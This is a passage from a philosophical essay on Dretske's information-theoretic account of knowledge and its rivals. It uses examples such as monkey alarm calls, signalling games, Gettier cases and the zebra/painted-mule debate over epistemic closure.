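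In 2011 Demir raised what looks like a better objection, that the theory lets signals carry some conjunctions too easily. Suppose a monkey's call carries the information that there is an eagle. The least far-fetched way for "there is an eagle and Saturn has rings" to be false is for there to be no eagle, in which case the monkey would not have called. So under the theory, the call carries the information that there is an eagle and Saturn has rings. Yet it does not carry the information that Saturn has rings, because the monkey would have called at the eagle even if Saturn had none. Something similar can happen under Dretske's definition, but only if the receiver is already certain that Saturn has rings.

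Copying is also a problem for a counterfactual account. *Properties of Information Flow*, a post on The Informational Turn, points out that the xerox principle holds on Dretske's account but not on a counterfactual one. Suppose an old monkey, which never mistakes a vulture for an eagle, calls at an eagle, and a young monkey, which has seen nothing, repeats the call. The young monkey would have stayed silent without the old monkey's call, and the old monkey would have stayed silent without the eagle. But the eagle has frightened off a vulture that would otherwise have landed in front of the young monkey and made it call. On a counterfactual account, the young monkey's call therefore carries information about the old monkey's call, which carries information about the eagle, but the young monkey's call carries no information about the eagle.

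Dretske would say that the chain was broken from the start. If a monkey also calls at vultures, its call does not make it certain that another monkey has called. This seems a better description of the case than saying that information gets through each step and is then lost.

### How far the call moves the probabilities

Other philosophers keep the probabilities but don't require them to reach 1. Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, measures the information in a signal by how far it changes probabilities. He also rejects Grice's division between natural and non-natural meaning. He thinks all meaning is natural, and that conventional meaning is a variety of it that evolution and learning produce.

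His main tool is a game from the philosopher David Lewis. A sender sees which of two equally likely states holds and sends one of two signals. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses one of two acts, and both players win if the act suits the state. In one version, the sender has an urn for each state, with balls for the two signals, and the receiver has an urn for each signal, with balls for the two acts. Each player chooses by drawing a ball from the urn for the state or signal they see. After a win, each puts the ball back and adds another of the same kind.

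Suppose each urn begins with one ball of each kind. The signals then carry no information about the states. If the players win the first round in state 1 with signal A, the sender's urn for state 1 then holds two balls for A and one for B. Signal A now raises the probability of state 1 from 1/2 to 4/7, which is about 0.19 bits in its favour. Skyrms reports a proof that, with probability 1, players who keep playing approach a perfect code. But the urns never lose their original balls, so no signal makes a state certain. By Dretske's definition, the players would never send each other the information that state 1 holds, however well they did. This is a good reason to want a notion of information that comes in degrees.

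Skyrms distinguishes information about the state from information about what the receiver will do. If a monkey's call raises the probability that the others run for the bushes from 0.02 to 0.8, it carries about 5.3 bits in favour of their running. A signal can carry the maximum of both kinds and still be useless, for example if it always identifies the state but the receiver always responds with the wrong act.

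Skyrms defines the content of a signal as a list of how much the signal changes the probability of each state, using Fano's measure. The eagle call's list has 3.58 bits for an eagle and −1.25 for no eagle. *The flow of information in signaling games* presents this content as a generalisation of what philosophers call a proposition. A proposition only rules out some possibilities, whereas the list also shows how much the signal raises or lowers the probability of each of the others.

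Scarantino finds two faults in this. First, a bare list of numbers does not specify which states they belong to, so a leopard call with the same effect on the probability of a leopard would have the same content as the eagle call. He acknowledges that labelling the numbers easily fixes this. Second, the list leaves out the final probabilities. We can recover them in the eagle case because there are only two states, and their probabilities must add up to 1 both before and after the call. With three states, this no longer works. Suppose one troop is feeding quietly, while another has just heard a predator moving about and suspects a leopard, and both hear the same call.

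| State | Quiet troop, before and after | Alarmed troop, before and after | Change in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eagle | 0.01, 0.04 | 0.19, 0.76 | 2 |
| Leopard | 0.04, 0.01 | 0.76, 0.19 | −2 |
| Neither | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.05, 0.05 | 0 |

The changes are identical, but the quiet troop might reasonably go on feeding, while the alarmed troop should take cover from an eagle.

The final probabilities are not enough either, since they would be the same for a signal that left the probabilities unchanged. In his *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, Peter Godfrey-Smith says there is probably no need to pick one kind of content as the right one. Scarantino includes both the change in probability and the final probability. For him, the eagle call supports the presence of an eagle by 3.58 bits and leaves it with a probability of 0.6. The call also counts against there being no eagle by 1.25 bits and leaves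 that with a probability of 0.4. Carnap noticed in 1950 that people who say evidence confirms a hypothesis may mean either that the hypothesis is now probable or that it is more probable than before, and Dretske's definition requires both.

The measure is symmetric. An eagle raises the probability of a call from 0.075 to 0.9, which is also a factor of 12, so the eagle carries 3.58 bits in favour of the call. This symmetry makes sense if information is just evidence, because someone who sees the eagle first can predict the call. But nothing in the measure makes the call a sign of the eagle rather than the eagle a sign of the call.

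On these accounts, a signal can carry information in favour of each of two claims without carrying information in favour of their conjunction. Suppose the probability that an eagle is present is 0.05, the probability that a leopard is present is also 0.05, and the probability that both are present is 0.02. A general alarm might raise each of the first two probabilities to 0.46 but lower the third to 0.01, because monkeys rarely see the two predators together. The alarm then carries information in favour of an eagle and in favour of a leopard, but against both being present.

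Copying works better, provided that each copy depends only on the one before it. Suppose a second monkey repeats 80% of the calls it hears and calls on 2% of other occasions. When the second monkey calls, the probability of an eagle is about 0.46, which is less than 0.6 but still nine times the original 0.05. If a copy also depends on something else, information can reverse along the chain, as it did with the penguin in the zoo.

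### Which of Dretske's aims to keep

Scarantino gives up two of Dretske's aims, making information independent of minds and explaining knowledge. He does so to keep two others, respecting the ordinary idea that information is what one can learn from a signal and making sense of how cognitive scientists use the term.

Besides the dependence on background data, he sees a conflict between explaining knowledge and explaining behaviour. A rat learns to freeze at a tone that usually comes before an electric shock. Psychologists explain this by the information the tone carries about shocks, but a belief formed this way can be false, so the information does not guarantee knowledge.

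This shows that the two jobs need different amounts of support, but not that they need different theories. In *Information without Truth*, Scarantino and Piccinini (2010) themselves treat the information Dretske needed for knowledge as a limiting case of the graded kind. A single theory could use the whole scale to explain behaviour and its upper end to explain knowledge. Scarantino's claim that no theory can achieve all of Dretske's aims therefore depends mainly on his argument about background data.

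### Correlations that hold for a reason

For Scarantino, even an accidental correlation can carry information. Ruth Millikan required in 2000 that there be a reason why the correlation continues over time or from one place to another. Nicholas Shea gave this idea a more formal version in 2007. A state R carries the correlational information that condition C obtains if and only if, within some region and period, and for a common natural reason,

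chance(C given R) > chance(C given no R)

The eagle call easily meets Shea's condition. The chance of an eagle is 0.6 with a call and about 0.005 without one, because monkeys call when they see large birds of prey. An animal can exploit such a correlation because it will probably still hold tomorrow. Scarantino objects to part of Shea's wording. If R raised the chance of C from 0.01 to 0.02, he thinks it would be misleading to say that R carries the information *that* C obtains. He would say that R carries information *about* C.

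Scarantino uses an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman to argue that a signal can carry information even when there is no reason for the correlation. Suppose every coin in Goodman's pocket happens to be silver, and you know this. If you then learn that a certain coin is in his pocket, you can tell that it is silver, even though nothing explains the pattern and a copper coin would not turn to silver if he put it there. Scarantino thinks a reason for the correlation matters only to whether information arrives reliably.

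The example works because your knowledge already includes the coin in question. A monkey that hears a call has a record only of earlier eagles, and that record is a good guide to today's only if something keeps calls and eagles connected. So Scarantino is right that the definition need not require a reason for the correlation, but most animals' signals depend on one. He accepts that an account of representation may have to restore the requirement.

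Millikan later objected that Shea's definition does not specify which region to use, the same difficulty that her magnetic bacteria example raises. Suppose the troop's calls come equally often from two valleys, and 90% are right in the northern valley but only 30% in the southern, which gives 60% overall. When a monkey in the north calls, the probability of an eagle is 0.9 if one counts only the northern valley and 0.6 if one counts both. A star-shaped area around the monkey could give yet another figure.

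Her rule of counting the cases that the animal or its species has encountered does not determine which probability to use, because the two samples can differ. For a monkey that has never left the northern valley, its own sample gives 0.9 and the species' sample might give 0.6. The monkey's own sample seems right if it learned how to respond to the call, and the species' sample seems right if it inherited the response. Scarantino regards either sample as one kind of background data among many. Another kind would be what the monkey has noticed about the caller, such as that it is young and often wrong.

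### Calls when there is no eagle

On 30 of the 75 occasions when a monkey calls, there is no eagle. Grice would not have said that a call on one of those 30 occasions means an eagle, and Cohen and Meskin's theory gives the same verdict. In 2013 Millikan also held that something can be a natural sign only of what actually occurs. If Johnny's fever comes from flu, it is not a sign of measles, however often fevers go with measles.

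Unlike Dretske, Scarantino and Piccinini hold that a signal carries natural information that something is the case by making it more probable, even if it turns out to be false. On their view, a ringing doorbell carries the information that a visitor is at the door even when a child has rung it and run away. They had previously described natural information as requiring truth.

Much of the disagreement with Dretske disappears once we distinguish "information that" from "information about". Scarantino and Piccinini accept that a signal cannot carry the information *that* there is an eagle unless there is one. But they point out that Dretske himself wrote that "information about s comes in degrees", so he could allow a false alarm to carry information about eagles. The false alarm conveys that an eagle is more probable than before, given what the hearers know, and this is true. A monkey with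 a clear view of the empty sky has different background data, so for it the call may not make an eagle probable at all.

Scarantino disputes Millikan's account with an example in which a patient initially has a 0.1 probability each of having dengue, measles and flu. Fever changes these probabilities to 0.0001, 0.99 and 0.1001 respectively. Scarantino reads Millikan as requiring only two things for the fever to be a sign of a disease: a non-accidental pattern connecting them, and that the patient has the disease. If the patient has dengue, the fever would then be a sign of dengue, although it made dengue a thousand times less likely. Adding a requirement that the sign raise the probability of the disease would exclude dengue but not flu. If the patient has flu but not measles, the fever would still be a sign of flu, which it barely supports, and not of measles, which it strongly supports.

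As her remark about Johnny suggests, Millikan could answer the dengue case by saying that a fever is a sign of dengue only if dengue caused it. That fits how a doctor might talk after making the diagnosis, but it doesn't help a doctor who has only the thermometer and can't tell from it that the patient has flu.

Explaining behaviour raises the same difficulty. Suppose a bell nearly always precedes a shock, but once in a thousand trials it precedes sugar pellets. On that trial, the rat freezes before the pellets come. On Scarantino's reading of Millikan, the bell was then a sign of pellets and not of a shock, which doesn't explain why the rat froze. Similarly, monkeys run for the bushes at all 75 calls, and an explanation that applied only to the 45 correct ones would leave out 30 cases of the same behaviour.

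Whether information expressed in words must be true is a separate question. Luciano Floridi, in *From Data to Semantic Information* (2003), agreed with Dretske that false semantic information is not information. He later argued that negating every truth in a chemistry manuscript would destroy its information, which would make no sense if falsehoods were information too. Scarantino and Piccinini reply that the manuscript would lose its original information and gain different, less valuable information. Replacing its contents with equally informative truths about biology would also remove the information about chemistry.

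de Medeiros (2026), in *Floridi's Semantic Information Revisited*, identifies a paradox about contradictions as one of the main motives for Floridi's theory. If a sentence is more informative the more possibilities it excludes, a contradiction is the most informative sentence of all, since it excludes everything. Requiring truth removes the problem. But the paradox gives no reason to require truth of natural information, because no signal can raise the probability of a contradiction above zero.

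### Replacing truth with inference

*Towards an Inferentialist Account of Information through Proof-Theoretic Semantics* (Collinson, Eckhardt and Pym, 2026) changes Dretske's requirement of truth in another way. It starts from his ideas that information is about something, is true, and can be transmitted, but replaces truth with inferability. On this account, a piece of information consists of a claim and a set of basic rules, called a base. A receiver can use the information if the claim follows from those rules together with the receiver's own.

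In one of their examples, allies share a store of intelligence. An allied agent and a hostile one may be able to derive different things from it because they bring different rules. This approach also fits the shell game, where the first player can combine the fact that the third shell is empty with what he saw earlier and derive that the peanut is under shell 4, but the newcomer cannot. Because this approach treats what a receiver brings as an ability to make inferences rather than as knowledge, it might also help with the circularity in Dretske's definition.

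The alarm call is a harder case. If a monkey's base contains a rule for inferring an eagle from a call, the monkey can derive on each of the 75 occasions that there is an eagle, including the 30 when there is none. Without the rule, it can derive nothing about eagles from the call. Adding the fact that the caller is young and often wrong would not help, because in this logic a larger base never removes a conclusion. The system can represent numbers, but its inferences do not come in degrees.

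Collinson and colleagues conjecture that a version of the truth requirement still holds, because their inferences have to be valid. But validity here depends only on the rules in the base. They leave for later work what makes those rules correct, which a theory of natural information has to answer by explaining how calls depend on eagles.

### Comparing the accounts

We need the probabilities to explain why the troop runs for cover, because the monkeys respond the same way to true and false alarms. But whether a monkey has found out that there is an eagle depends on a relation that holds only if the eagle is there. Cohen and Meskin's theory supplies such a relation, but a monkey that would have trusted any of the 30 false alarms may still have been right by luck.

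| Account | What the eagle call carries | Conjunction holds | Copying holds | Needs a receiver | Can support knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske | Not the information that there is an eagle | Yes | Yes | Only through k, which can be empty | Yes, but not from this call |
| Cohen and Meskin | Information about an eagle, if there is one and the monkey would not have called without it | Yes | No | No | Ensures truth, but may allow luck |
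| Skyrms | 3.58 bits for an eagle, −1.25 for no eagle | No | In simple chains, but weaker at each step | Only for information about acts | Not by itself |
| Scarantino | The same, plus final probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 | No | As for Skyrms | Only background data, which may be hypothetical | Only at a probability of 1 |
| Millikan (2000) and Shea | Information about an eagle, while the correlation holds for a reason | No | As for Skyrms | For Millikan, to fix which cases count | Not by itself |
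| Collinson and colleagues | That there is an eagle, for a receiver with a suitable rule | Yes | Yes | Only a set of rules | Only if the rules are correct |

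## Judging whether a belief is knowledge

Dretske required certainty because he wanted to define knowledge in terms of information. His 1981 definition covers only facts that generate a positive amount of information, which means facts that could have been otherwise:

a person knows that s is F if and only if the information that s is F causes, or causally sustains, that person's belief that s is F

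The definition doesn't need a separate requirement that the belief be true, since nothing can carry the information that s is F unless s is F. It also doesn't mention reasons or evidence. Dretske took belief for granted at this stage and tried to explain it later in the book.

Dretske meant his definition of knowledge for perceptual knowledge about a particular thing, such as seeing that this is blue or that this is a dog. But Lipson and Savitt (1987), in *A Dilemma For Causal Reliabilist Theories of Knowledge*, point out that several of his examples involve inference. People learn the voltage from the position of a needle, the location of a peanut from the empty shells, and the news of someone's death from a newspaper.

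### How information can cause a belief

For Dretske, information causes a belief when the feature of the signal that carries the information causes the belief. In his example, a friend has agreed to knock three times quickly, pause, and knock three times again. If nobody else knocks that way, the pattern carries the information that the friend has arrived. The loudness and pitch carry no information about who is there. If the pattern makes you believe that your friend has arrived, then the information causes your belief, and you know who is at the door. The same knocks may frighten a fly, rattle the windows and disturb the people upstairs, but the information does not cause those effects, because any knocks that loud would have had them.

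Suppose you are so eager to see your friend that you would have taken any knock for hers. The knock you hear still carries the information that she has arrived, but its pattern plays no part in causing your belief, so you don't know that she is there.

Dretske thought that talk of information becomes useful when physically different signals produce the same belief, though here one could simply call the pattern the cause and leave information out. A driver, for example, might find out that the tank is nearly empty from a needle, seen from any angle and in any light, or from a passenger's remark. These signals share no physical property that would explain why they all lead to that belief.

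Alvin Plantinga objected that the right signal might cause a belief in the wrong way, for instance by triggering a device that stimulates the brain directly. Jäger therefore adds that the causal chain must not be deviant, but concedes that it has proved hard to say what makes a chain deviant. Dretske's definition already excludes some of these cases. If any noise would have made the device produce the belief, the pattern of knocks is irrelevant and the person does not know. If the device responds only to the agreed pattern, it is less clear that anything is wrong, since a cochlear implant also responds to sound by stimulating nerves directly.

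"Causally sustains" covers people who already hold a belief when the information arrives. Someone might believe out of wishful thinking that a friend has arrived, then hear the agreed knock and hold the belief because of that. It is hard to say when information sustains a belief rather than merely arriving after it. Lipson and Savitt, drawing on a New Yorker report about how President Reagan came by his beliefs, describe a "teflon" belief, one that virtually no information about its subject could dislodge. Suppose Reagan holds such a belief, it happens to be true, and he then receives the information that it is true. They argue that Dretske cannot deny that the information sustains the belief without also denying it in the cases he wants to count as knowledge.

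Even if the information would have produced the belief had the president not already held it, he still doesn't seem to know. This is a gap in the definition, although it affects only beliefs that people held before they had the information.

### A good channel that nobody has checked

Many philosophers have held the KK thesis, that to know something, a person must also know that they know it. Dretske's externalism commits him to rejecting it, though, according to Jäger, he accepted that sceptical worries undermine people's knowledge that they know.

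Suppose an honest messenger replaces the lazy one without the employer noticing. The next memo looks like all the others, and the employer trusts it just as much. On Dretske's account, the employer now knows who drew the short straw, though he would not have known if the lazy messenger had still been delivering the memos.

Keith Lehrer, who wrote one of the 1983 commentaries with Stewart Cohen, thought that views of this kind leave out something essential. According to UC Davis' *Lecture Notes, Lehrer's Theory of Knowledge, Chapter 7*, his complaint was that people can possess this kind of information more or less automatically, without reflection. In Lehrer's best-known example, a surgeon secretly implants a device in a man called Truetemp that gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature. Truetemp has no idea why he has these beliefs and never checks them. Lehrer held that Truetemp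 doesn't know the temperature, but Dretske's definition implies that he does, as long as the device is reliable and its reading causes the belief.

One possible compromise uses the philosopher Ernest Sosa's distinction between "animal knowledge" and "reflective knowledge". Dretske would be explaining the first and Lehrer the second. This suits Dretske fairly well, since he wanted an account on which a frog could know things. But it means giving up the claim that information can replace justification everywhere, because reflective knowledge would still require the person to have some reason to trust the channel.

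### Gettier, the lottery and the barns

Dretske said that his account avoids Gettier's problem because information, unlike a justified belief, has to be true. No signal carried the information that Jones would get the job, because he didn't get it. But Smith's conclusion that the man who would get the job had ten coins in his pocket was true, so one still has to check that no signal carried that information.

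In Gettier's first case, no signal Smith received carried the information that the man who would get the job had ten coins in his pocket. What the president said and the coins in Jones's pocket left it possible that someone else would get the job and have a different number of coins. Nobody could dismiss the possibility that the president was wrong as irrelevant, because he was wrong. Smith also lacked the information that Jones owned a Ford or Brown was in Barcelona, since Jones did not own a Ford and nothing that reached Smith depended on where Brown was. In both cases, Dretske's theory implies that Smith lacks knowledge, and we don't have to choose which possibilities are relevant to reach that result.

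The theory handles the case of a stopped clock just as easily, since the clock reads three o'clock whatever the time is. The Informational Turn's *Dretske’s Account of Knowledge Against Some Epistemological Cases* applies the theory to someone who mistakes a big hairy sheepdog for a sheep while a real sheep is hidden behind it. The sight of the dog does not make it certain that there is a sheep in the field, so this person does not know that there is one.

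This verdict depends on how the dog behaves. Suppose the dog never enters a field unless there are sheep in it. The sight of the dog then carries the information that there is a sheep in the field, and it causes someone who mistakes the dog for a sheep to believe this. By Dretske's definition, that person knows this, which seems wrong. Dretske could reply that his definition concerns beliefs about the thing perceived, and that the belief that *this animal* is a sheep is false. But the person also perceives the field, and correctly believes that it has a sheep in it.

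In a fair lottery with a million tickets and one winner, each holder has excellent grounds for believing that their ticket will lose. Nearly all of them are right, but none of them knows it before the draw. Dretske's theory gives this result because every ticket in a fair lottery has a small chance of winning. For a single ticket, that chance amounts to an uncertainty of about 0.00002 bits.

It is harder to explain how the same people can learn from a newspaper that they lost. Suppose the paper misprints one winning number in 100,000. The chance of error is then greater than the chance of winning was, yet readers seem able to know that they lost. Dretske can allow this only by treating the absence of a misprint as a channel condition, so the contrast between knowing from the newspaper and not knowing from the odds depends on a choice about what to hold fixed.

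The case of the twins depends on a similar choice. You can't learn that Jimmy is home by seeing the boy at the door if the boy could be Johnny, but you can if Johnny has moved abroad. The theory requires a signal to exclude the relevant alternatives, but it doesn't settle whether Johnny is one of them if he has gone away for a month and might return early.

Henry's barn is the clearest example. If his county has nine facades and one real barn, the probability that he is looking at a real barn, given how it looks, is 1/10. If he had already learned which nine were facades, he would know that this one was real. But if only the field beside him counts, the probability is 1 even without this knowledge. Adding counties full of real barns would raise the probability, but not to 1 while the nine facades still counted. As The Informational Turn notes, it is not clear that Henry lacks knowledge, and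 someone who thinks he has it can ignore the facades without changing the theory.

Dretske's gullible man knows there are elephants in your backyard once he has seen them, because the definition of knowledge depends on what caused his belief, not on what else could have caused it. But a lie could also have produced the belief, so it does not carry the information that there are elephants there. Oddly, this means that if he tells you about the elephants, you can't learn from him that they are there, even though he knows it and is telling the truth.

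### The drop of water

J. Christopher Maloney offered a harder case in 1983. Bob lives before scientists have discovered that water is H2O, but he believes it is because he read a science fiction story whose author guessed so. When a raindrop falls on his hand, he concludes that H2O has fallen on it. Since water is H2O, the drop carries this information and causes Bob to believe it. But it seems wrong to call his belief knowledge, because his only basis for connecting water with H2O is the author's guess.

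The Informational Turn suggests that the guess, as well as the information, caused Bob's belief. This seems to be the right explanation, but the definition does not require information to be the *only* cause. Nearly every belief has other causes, including the concepts a person has learned. One could also require that any other belief the person relies on be knowledge. That would exclude both Bob and someone who guesses that smoke means fire.

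The repair has a problem when the connecting belief could not have been false. Many philosophers think that water could not have been anything but H2O. If so, the fact that water is H2O generates no information, and Dretske's definition does not explain how anyone knows it. A modern chemist then seems to fail the new requirement, just as Bob does. The Informational Turn also suggests counting only information that is of value to the receiver, given the connections the receiver knows about, but this too needs an account of how people know those connections.

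Anthony Doyle argued in 1985 that most of the alleged counterexamples fail because, on a careful reading of Dretske's theory, the information is missing. This reply works for the sheepdog in an ordinary field, but not for Bob. Morris (1990), in *Knowledge and the Regularity Theory of Information*, concluded that nobody can tighten the theory enough without bringing justification back in. That conclusion seems too strong if it means that every knower needs an argument. Requiring Bob to learn his chemistry from a good source would be enough, and he could meet that requirement without being able to say why the source is good.

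### Facts that could not have been otherwise

A mathematical fact generates 0 bits of information, and every signal carries at least that much, so if only the amount mattered, any lucky guess in mathematics would be knowledge. Under the definition in terms of probabilities, nobody could know a mathematical fact, because a signal carries information only if it raises a probability to 1 from a lower value. The probability that 91 is not prime was already 1, since 91 is 7 × 13. No signal can carry this information, so even someone who had worked out the factors could not know it.

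So either every true mathematical belief counts as knowledge or none does. Dretske avoided this by excluding mathematical knowledge from his theory, which is reasonable for an account of perception. But people often deduce further knowledge from what they perceive, and to do so they have to know that the conclusion follows. That it follows is also a necessary truth, so the same problem arises for knowledge gained by deduction.

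### Causes, regularities and tracking

Dretske classed his account, along with David Armstrong's, as a version of the "regularity analysis" of knowledge. It is stricter than theories that require only a generally reliable way of forming beliefs. A method that is right 999,999 times in a million is very reliable, but it doesn't let anyone know that a lottery ticket will lose. Because his account is this strict, Dretske has to ignore some ways in which ordinary instruments fail. A theory of reliability also has to say which cases count. According to Lipson and Savitt, for example, it is unclear whether a process that leads someone to believe that s is F must be reliable about s or about things that are F. Dretske's account still requires this choice, though it makes the choice easier to see.

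Goldman's 1967 causal theory required a suitable causal connection between a fact and the belief in it. Jimmy's arrival causes you to believe that he is home, so under this theory you seem to know it even if you could not tell him from Johnny, whereas under Dretske's you do not. Nozick required that, using the same method, the person would not have believed the claim if it had been false and would have believed it if it had been true. This gives many of the same results as Dretske's definition, but it concerns the belief directly, while Dretske first asks what information the signal carries and then whether that information caused the belief.

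A case from Saul Kripke shows how much this can matter. Suppose that nobody can paint a barn facade red, and Henry sees a real red barn. On Nozick's account, he can know that it is a red barn, because he would not have believed this if it were false. But he does not know that it is a barn, because if it had not been one, it might have been a white facade, which he would also have taken for a barn. On Dretske's account, the look of the red barn carries both the information that it is a red barn and the information that it is a barn. If Henry believes that it is a barn because of its shape alone, he doesn't know that it is. But if he deduces this from its being a red barn, he does know, because its colour has helped to cause his belief.

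### Zebras and painted mules

This deduction looks ordinary, and most philosophers accept a general principle, called closure, that allows it. In *Conclusive Reasons*, McBride (2017) uses John Hawthorne's version, on which someone who knows P and comes to believe Q by competently deducing it from P, while still knowing P, thereby knows Q. Alspector-Kelly writes in *Against Knowledge Closure* that many philosophers consider a theory seriously undermined, if not refuted, if it rejects closure.

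From 1970 on, Dretske rejected the principle that someone who knows one thing, and knows that it implies a second, also knows the second. His best-known example is a visitor to a zoo who sees a striped animal in a pen marked "Zebra". The visitor can see that the animal is a zebra, and knows that a zebra is not a mule cleverly painted with stripes. But the visitor doesn't seem to know that the animal is not a painted mule, because they have done nothing to check.

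Dretske (2014), in *The Case against Closure*, compared knowledge with regret. Tom regrets drinking three martinis last night. He knows it follows that he drank something, but he does not regret drinking something. This shows that a person can have an attitude toward one thing without having it toward everything they know follows from it. It doesn't show much about knowledge, because people get new knowledge by deduction and do not usually get new regrets that way.

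His examples about perception are more convincing. At a party, you can see that there is wine left in a bottle, but you can't see that the liquid isn't coloured water, which would look the same. You may know that it is wine because you tasted it earlier. So your reason for believing that there is wine left is not a reason for believing that the liquid isn't coloured water. Dretske noted that this does not refute closure, since you might still need to have tasted the wine, or to have some other reason, to know that there is wine left.

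Dretske called consequences that perception cannot reach "heavyweight" implications. One can produce them at will by describing something that would look exactly like what a person sees but is incompatible with it, and then denying that it is the case. If there are cookies in a jar, it follows that the jar is not empty. This is a lightweight implication, and looking is a good way to find it out. It also follows that the cookies are not a hallucination, but this implication is heavyweight because a hallucination could look the same.

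Dretske argued that if closure held, people could know something by looking only if they also knew all its heavyweight implications. Since they don't know these, he argued, the sceptic would be right. Rejecting closure lets people keep their ordinary knowledge, but it also means accepting remarks such as "I know I have hands, but I don't know that I'm not a handless brain in a vat", which Keith DeRose called abominable. Dretske replied that such a remark might be absurd to make and still be true, because its second half introduces possibilities that people normally ignore. That defence is coherent, but it needs independent support, such as an account of knowledge on which closure fails. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Closure Principle* quotes his view that any account based on relevant alternatives leads "naturally" but "not inevitably" to the failure of closure.

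### Jäger's argument

Jäger's objection that the sight of your hands would refute the sceptic belongs to a larger argument, that Dretske's own theory of information commits him to closure. Let r be the sight of the animal, and k what the visitor already knows. The argument for the zebra is then:

1. P(zebra given r and k) = 1, and P(zebra given k) < 1, because the sight carries the information that the animal is a zebra.
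2. If the animal is a zebra, it is not a painted mule.
3. So P(not a painted mule given r and k) = 1.
4. P(not a painted mule given k) < 1.
5. So the sight also carries the information that the animal is not a painted mule.

Suppose the visitor then deduces that the animal is not a painted mule. The sight of the animal caused the belief that it is a zebra, which helped to cause the belief that it is not a painted mule. The sight also carries the information that it is not a painted mule, and Jäger could see nothing else that Dretske might require for the visitor to know this. Dretske would then have to give up either his theory of information or his answer to the sceptic. Jäger reports that Dretske accepted the arguments, in correspondence and at a conference, but was fairly optimistic about repairing the theory.

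Step 3 is sound, because a consequence is always at least as probable as what it follows from. The argument depends on step 4, which comes from the clause "given k alone, less than 1" in Dretske's definition. This clause already shows that information cannot be closed in general, since no signal carries the information that the animal is either a zebra or not a zebra, which is a trivial consequence, but Jäger needs closure only for denials of sceptical hypotheses.

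An example with invented numbers illustrates the clause. Suppose that before looking, the visitor knows only that the pen holds a zebra, an ordinary mule or a camel, and that the zebra has a probability of 0.5. One can either ignore painted mules or give them a probability of 0.01, subtracted from the camel's.

| Claim about the animal | Before looking, ignoring painted mules | After seeing stripes | Before looking, counting painted mules | After seeing stripes |
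|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is a zebra | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| It is not an ordinary mule | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| It is not a painted mule | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

If one ignores the possibility of painted mules, the stripes carry the information that the animal is a zebra and that it is not an ordinary mule. They do not carry the information that it isn't a painted mule, because that was certain before the visitor looked. If one includes the possibility of painted mules, the stripes no longer carry the information that the animal is a zebra. They also make it slightly more likely that the animal is a painted mule, since a painted mule would be expected to have stripes.

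Jäger needs both a 1 for the zebra after looking and a figure below 1 for "not a painted mule" before looking. No choice of numbers gives both, for the same reason that a voltmeter's reading cannot show that its spring is sound. Bayes's theorem makes this exact. If h is the hypothesis that the animal is a painted mule, then

P(h given r and k) = P(r given h and k) × P(h given k) / P(r given k)

If neither of the two probabilities multiplied together is zero, h still has a nonzero probability after the visitor looks, so the animal is not certain to be a zebra. In the table, the probability of a painted mule rises from 0.01 to 0.01/0.51, or about 0.02.

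The visitor could get the information that the animal is not a painted mule in another way. If a keeper scrubs it hard enough to remove paint and the stripes stay on, the probability that it is not a painted mule rises from 0.98 to 1, so the result carries that information. The animal is then certain to be a zebra, even when painted mules are included among the possibilities.

### Baumann's way out

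Baumann (2006), in *Information, Closure, and Knowledge*, also rejected step 4, but for a different reason. Jäger had inferred the step from Dretske's view that people cannot know that sceptical hypotheses are false, and Baumann pointed out that it does not follow. For example, people might never be able to find out whether Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is true, but nobody could infer from that how probable the conjecture is.

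Baumann then argued directly that the probability in step 4 is 1. Background knowledge, k, consists of ordinary facts about the world, such as that nobody else walks the way Jack does. If there are people who walk, there is a material world. So k already guarantees a material world, and seeing Jack cannot raise the probability that there is one.

This argument works well for the material world, but less well for the zebra. An animal could be in a zoo, in a pen marked "Zebra", and still be a painted mule. Baumann wrote that an analogous argument covers such cases but did not give it. A defender of closure could also object that if k is what the visitor *knows*, and k implies that there is a material world, then the visitor was already in a position to know that there is one.

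The start of the recursion that removes k from the definition causes more trouble. A receiver's first piece of knowledge has to come from a signal when k is empty, and an empty k implies nothing about the material world. If a signal is a physical event, such as light reaching an eye, it could not happen without a material world. Unless the probability of a material world was already 1, the light would carry the information that there is one, which Dretske denied. Bayes's theorem doesn't avoid this result, because the signal would have zero probability without a material world.

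Dretske can avoid this result by treating the material world as a channel condition. He held that channel conditions generate no information for a signal to carry, so the clause in step 4 fails even when k is empty. The same answer applies to painted mules in an ordinary zoo. This answer seems better than Baumann's, but it makes the denial of closure depend on what one may hold fixed.

It also depends heavily on a clause that seemed intended only to stop signals from carrying information about what was already certain. Jäger considers someone who sees Jenny approaching and then hears her voice. By Dretske's definition, the voice doesn't carry the information that she is there, since this is already certain. The listener still knows she is there, because the earlier sight of her carried that information. In the zoo, the probability of painted mules is 0 because of what one holds fixed, not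 because an earlier signal to the visitor excluded them. This is a reason to deny that the visitor has information about them, though a defender of closure may still think that deduction can give knowledge without new information.

### Later answers

Dretske replied to Jäger in 2006 that one thing can imply another without carrying the information that the other is true. The xerox principle therefore does not lead to closure, because it applies to chains of information, not chains of logical consequence. He then has to restrict his claim about nesting, so that a signal that a card is square carries the information that it is a rectangle only if that was not already certain.

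Shackel (2006), in *Shutting Dretske's Door*, found two flaws in Jäger's argument but still thought Dretske was committed to closure in some cases where he wanted to deny it. As Baumann describes it, Shackel's principle adds the condition that the consequence had a probability below 1 beforehand. Baumann called the principle trivial because this condition can never hold for sceptical hypotheses. But it does hold for the claim that the animal is not an ordinary mule, and the principle gives the right result there. Dretske should therefore accept the principle, which doesn't undermine his position on the painted mule.

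Hawthorne's objection is harder to answer. He argued that rejecting closure means rejecting distribution, the principle that someone who knows that P and Q are both true can also know P by deducing it. One way to show this starts from a principle in the Stanford Encyclopedia's article, that someone who knows p, and believes q because they know it is equivalent to p, also knows q. The animal is a zebra if and only if it is a zebra and not a painted mule. So the visitor, who knows that it is a zebra, also knows that it is a zebra and not a painted mule, and by distribution can know that it is not a painted mule.

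If we ignore painted mules, the probability of "a zebra and not a painted mule" rises from 0.5 to 1, so the stripes carry that information. But they do not carry the information that the animal is not a painted mule. Dretske therefore has to give up distribution for such cases, and it is hard to believe that someone could know two things together without being able to know each of them. In *Towards Closure on Closure*, Adams, Barker and Figurelli (2012) conclude that Hawthorne's arguments, and similar ones by Jonathan Vogel, fail against Dretske and Nozick.

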